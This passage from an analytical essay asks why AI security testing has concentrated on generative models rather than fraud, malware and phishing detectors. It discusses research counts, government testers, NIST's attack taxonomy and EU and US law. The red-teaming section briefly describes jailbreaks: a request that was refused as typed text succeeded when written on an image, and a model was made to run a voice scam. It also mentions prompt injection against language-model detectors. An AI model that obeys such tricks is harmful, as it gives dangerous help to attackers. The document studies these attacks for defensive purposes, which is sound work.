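The first two rows are the closest to a fair comparison. The 420 comes from *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (2026) and may include papers that use language models as security tools, for example to find bugs in software. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) collected 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, and only about half of them studied the security or safety of the models themselves. If the same were true of the 420, there would still be almost four papers a month on language models, compared with about two a month on models of every kind in the earlier period. The conferences may also have accepted more papers overall, which would account for some of the rise.

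The third and fourth rows are hard to compare because their sources select papers differently. They seem to point the other way, with adversarial examples ahead by more than ten to one. The 932 papers in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) come from a database kept by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models, and the database has no published rules for which papers it includes. The 2,806 come from a much broader list at Waseda University, which continues one that Carlini kept until September 2025. Carlini's list had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A classifier trained on the old list picks the new entries, and some of them may concern language models. The Waseda list shows that research on adversarial examples is still very active, though possibly few of the papers involve a deployed system.

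The review in the last row comes closest to covering fraud models. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) covers 53 papers that propose new attacks on models that read rows of features, such as a payment's amount and time. The number of papers rose until 2021 and then levelled off. Nineteen concerned cybersecurity and only five concerned finance. The search required the phrase "tabular data", which many papers on fraud or malware never use, and it excluded attacks that change a real file before software extracts its features. The review therefore misses much of the work on malware described earlier.

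Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that interest in generative AI may have drawn researchers away after 2021. They offer no direct evidence for this, and a small field can also level off once researchers have answered its first questions. Their most cited papers all appeared between 2018 and 2021, which fits either explanation.

Interest in generative models also grew quickly by broader measures. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that three large machine-learning conferences accepted over 100 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, and that their share of all papers grew more than 25-fold. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on attacking or constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, partly because companies were releasing chat models. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity*, from a research group at Georgetown University,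 ranks language-model security among the 50 fastest-growing topics in its map of science.

None of these counts covers papers on deployed detectors from before ChatGPT to the present. Many researchers have clearly started working on language models, but it is only an inference that they gave up work on detectors to do so. The leading conferences published about four detector papers in three years, so there was little of this research to give up.

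### Public testers and private ones

The government AI institutes set up since 2023 concentrate on generative models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. They study, for example, whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. They do not usually test a bank's fraud model or an antivirus product.

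Other testers do examine classifiers. NIST, the parent agency of the US center, and the Department of Homeland Security have both tested liveness checks, and private laboratories test antivirus products. The concentration on generative models is therefore specific to the new AI institutes. However, neither public agencies nor private laboratories test fraud models.

Companies publish little about this testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative products by October 2024. These figures cover only one company's generative products, so they can't show how Microsoft divides its effort between chatbots and detectors. Other Microsoft teams may test the models in Microsoft Defender without publishing anything.

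Anderson said that models got little attention except in security products, which suggests that security vendors did more testing than most companies. The interviews and surveys described earlier can't confirm this.

### How red teaming changed its meaning

In computer security, a red team may try to steal its own organisation's files, guess passwords or talk its way into a building. Testing whether a malware author can get a file past a scanner fits this meaning of red teaming well.

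When Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, the team looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and ways to evade classifiers, and in 2021 it still worked mostly on application security. After Microsoft released an AI-powered version of its search engine Bing in February 2023, the team increasingly tested whether products would generate hate speech, instructions for crimes or other harmful content, though it continued to look for security flaws.

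In one of its tests, a model that accepts both pictures and text usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but often complied when testers wrote the same request on a picture. In another, the team got a language model to run a scam and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could talk to a victim. In both tests, a model succeeded at a task that its developers wanted it to refuse. A classifier fails differently, by returning the wrong label.

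The term now also covers tests with no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their testers may imitate a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. A dangerous answer from a chatbot harms someone in distress even if nobody meant to mislead the model. Testing for such failures is useful, but it doesn't measure resistance to attack.

A company that says it has "red-teamed" a product could mean many things. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed research and recent industry exercises and found significant questions about what the term means and how it relates to red teaming in cybersecurity. They warn that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that look protective but achieve little.

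The meaning of "AI security" has changed in a similar way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that early work dealt mainly with fooling classifiers and poisoning their data. It treats those classifiers as narrow parts of larger systems, doing limited jobs such as fraud detection. The agenda focuses mainly on the most capable general-purpose models, so a researcher who followed it closely would have little reason to test a bank's fraud detector.

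One lesson from classifiers, to try simple attacks first, did carry over to generative models. Bullwinkel and colleagues support this advice by citing a study of 100 phishing pages by Apruzzese and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the pages evaded the detector, but it had marked them as uncertain. Their own experience is better evidence, since handwritten prompts often worked at least as well as gradient-based attacks.

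### NIST's two lists of attacks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates generative AI from "predictive AI", its term for roughly what this reference calls non-generative classifiers. It lists three main aims for attackers of predictive systems: disrupting the system, making it give wrong outputs, and extracting private information. For generative systems it adds a fourth, misuse, in which someone gets around a model's restrictions to obtain harmful help from it.

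Evasion is listed only among attacks on predictive systems, while prompt injection is listed only among attacks on generative ones, under all four of the attacker's aims. A phishing detector built on a language model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it returns a label, as a predictive system does, but a phisher can attack it with hidden instructions. A tester who chose one list based on the type of model could miss half of the likely attacks.

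The NIST report has about 30 pages on predictive AI and about 21 on generative AI. The previous edition concentrated on predictive AI and covered generative AI only in a preliminary way, according to a blog post by Cisco, whose staff helped write the update. NIST then added material on generative models. Staff from the British and American AI institutes co-wrote the report, so the institutes know about attacks on classifiers even though they seldom test for them.

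### Who has a legal duty to test

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets different duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

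Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit, to resist attempts to manipulate them. It mentions both data poisoning and adversarial examples. It doesn't specifically require adversarial testing, but a company would find it hard to show that its system is resistant without such testing.

Most of the detectors described earlier fall outside the high-risk category:

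| System | Position under the AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Malware, phishing and file-type classifiers, and alert triage | Not on the list of high-risk uses |
| Financial fraud detection | An explicit exception to the entry on credit scoring |
| Checking that a person matches an identity document | An explicit exception to the entry on biometrics |
| Traffic sign recognition | Left mainly to the EU's separate rules on approving vehicles |

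The exceptions exist because the high-risk list mostly covers systems that could treat people unfairly, for example by refusing them a job or a loan. Lawmakers were less concerned with systems whose main failure is to let a criminal through. But a fraud model can harm people by missing fraud as well as by blocking their payments, and because of the exception, Article 15 does nothing to reduce either harm.

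The duties for general-purpose models also began to apply earlier, in August 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Providers of the largest models will therefore have been required to run adversarial tests for more than two years before a credit-scoring company has to meet Article 15.

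State laws in the United States are narrower still. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both concern "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. California's act took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

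Classifiers fall far below that threshold. Magika, for example, was trained on a single graphics card in about a week. Even at a generous 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. California's law also addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Millions of small frauds that together stole the same amount would not qualify.

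Legal duties can't have started the concentration on generative models, because research interest grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, before any of these duties applied. They may help sustain it, because a company with a limited testing budget will spend it first on the tests it has to document.

### Access, reach and public failures

Detectors were already a minor subject before ChatGPT, so a good explanation should also account for those years. Several popular explanations fit only the period after its release.

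Ease of access helps explain why evaluation has concentrated on generative models. Anyone can open a chatbot account and start testing within minutes, whereas an outsider testing a bank's fraud model would have to attempt fraud and might never learn why a payment failed. Access also helps explain why researchers earlier preferred to work on images, since they could download labelled photographs and trained models for free. Among detectors, researchers have learned most about those they could obtain, including Chrome's phishing filter, the EMBER malware classifier and Magika.

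Access to chatbots has limits too. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that companies often update their models without announcing it, so others can't reproduce an attack or tell whether a defence has improved. Many researchers have studied these models anyway, so being able to start easily seems to matter more to them than being able to examine a system fully. This doesn't explain why a bank wouldn't test its own model, to which it has complete access.

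Evaluation effort may also have concentrated on generative models because one general-purpose model can serve many products, so a single test may help all of their users. If 1,000 companies use a model, a $200,000 test of it costs $200 per company. If 1,000 banks each have their own fraud model, testing them all at the same price would cost $200 million.

This saving is smaller than it looks, because the danger also depends on how each company uses the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of one language model used both to help with creative writing and to summarise patients' medical records. An error in a summary could harm a patient, so a hospital using it needs its own test. Some classifiers are also very widely used, yet few researchers outside one university seem to have attacked Chrome's phishing filter. Wide use may draw researchers to a system they can already study,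 but it doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

Chatbots also fail in public. When one insults a user or explains how to commit a crime, the user can post a screenshot that journalists understand immediately, whereas a missed card fraud appears on one customer's statement. The public failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay may have shaped companies' fears.

Generative models can also fail in more ways, so they take more work to test. A sign classifier with 50 labels can give only 49 wrong answers to a picture of a stop sign, and testers can check for all of them automatically. A chatbot can give harmful answers in too many forms to list, and people may disagree about whether a given answer is harmful. Chatbots therefore need more testing than detectors, but detectors still need to be tested.

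### Secrecy, losses and the pull of new models

Secrecy may make the concentration look greater than it is. Zhang (2026) notes in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that companies publish little about how they protect their models. A field can therefore look undefended in research papers when it isn't. A bank that found a weakness in its fraud model would have good reason to keep quiet, at least until it had fixed the weakness. Chatbot developers have similar reasons for secrecy but face more pressure to publish, partly because outsiders will find many of the weaknesses anyway.

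Security companies probably do a fair amount of testing that they keep secret. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of public evidence of testing elsewhere, because most of the practitioners whom researchers interviewed in confidence said they did little or nothing to protect their models. Outsiders would have to ask banks to find out how much testing they do.

Banks also learn from their losses, because customers complain when thieves get past a fraud model, and the bank can then work out how much it lost and whether a change to the model helped. A manager might reasonably ask why the bank should pay testers to simulate attacks when real ones happen every day. By contrast, a company can't wait until after an attack to learn whether its chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon.

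This is a sensible argument for testing generative models first, but a less convincing reason never to test detectors. Complaints reach the bank after the money has gone and show only what thieves have already tried. They are also poor feedback on rare, expensive attacks. If no analyst reads the alert about an intruder, the intruder may remain in the network for months, and the security team can learn little from the attack because it doesn't know about it.

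Researchers also have professional reasons to prefer new targets. Zhang argues that each new language model or interface gives them something else to attack, and that showing a single new failure is often enough for a publishable paper. A defence takes longer to demonstrate because it has to work against attackers who adapt to it. In 16 reviews of AI security research, Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. The ratio was higher at security conferences and journals, at 189 to 90. These figures don't compare chatbots with detectors, but they fit the idea that researchers go where they can easily show something new, which is harder with a random forest that a bank has used for five years.

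Funding may also have shifted toward language models, but none of the counts here measures it, so it isn't clear whether grants led researchers to work on these models or came after they had started.

Access, secrecy and the appeal of easy new results are the strongest explanations, since they apply both before and after ChatGPT. They drew effort towards image classifiers before its release and towards chatbots afterwards. The reach of general-purpose models, their public failures and the new laws help explain why chatbots attracted much more attention than image classifiers ever had.

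### Whether the emphasis is right

The best argument for concentrating on generative models is that they could do great harm and little is known about what form it would take. A detector has a known job, so its owner can usually list the ways it might fail, but new abilities in a general-purpose model can create dangers that nobody has listed. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that existing safety tests measure only the kinds of harm already recognised, and they use red teaming partly to look for others. If one such failure could cause a disaster, it makes sense to spend heavily on finding it early.

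Past research on classifiers also gives critics a reason not to ask for more. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a decade of work on adversarial robustness has yet to show much practical benefit. Its example is the 2013 paper by Szegedy's team, which has more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them from work on adversarial examples in image classification. The paper warns that research on language models and hacking could repeat the mistake if nobody studies how criminals actually use the models.

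But most of those thousands of papers studied image classifiers in the lab. They are evidence that another method for altering photographs would add little, but they provide little evidence about the value of testing a working fraud system, which hardly anyone has done publicly. The few tests of real products have been useful, and one led Google to change Gmail's defences.

The emphasis on generative models arguably leaves a gap, because organisations use classifiers so widely. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that predictive systems still made up most industrial uses of AI. *AI Security Priorities* is right that many of these systems are small parts of larger ones, but a small part can protect something important, as Magika does in Gmail.

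Detectors are also easier to test well. Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and measure than attacks on classifiers. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes. If a defence blocks answers with a filter similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers that the judge also misses. With a fraud model, testers can count the fraudulent payments that went through and add up the money. An extra week of testing is therefore more likely to give a clear result for a detector than for a chatbot.

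Classifier robustness is easy to measure, but this has not led to reliable defences. Rando and colleagues note that even the problem of making image classifiers resist tiny changes to an image remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. A bank that tests its fraud model may find a weakness it can't remove from the model and have to change the system around it, for example by delaying large payments to new recipients.

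Testing classifiers and testing generative models compete for staff less than they seem to. A fraud test needs people who know how thieves use stolen accounts, and the bank's own records, while a test of whether a chatbot could help make a weapon needs biologists and chemists. Some of the technical skills overlap, because the safety filters around chatbots are often classifiers too. Banks could start testing their fraud models without taking anyone away from an AI institute.

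A public agency could help by testing vendors' fraud models, much as NIST did in its liveness trial. Vendors would submit their models, and the agency would run them all on the same made-up customer data, so no bank would have to share its records. The test would also need simulated thieves who change their payments after each refusal.
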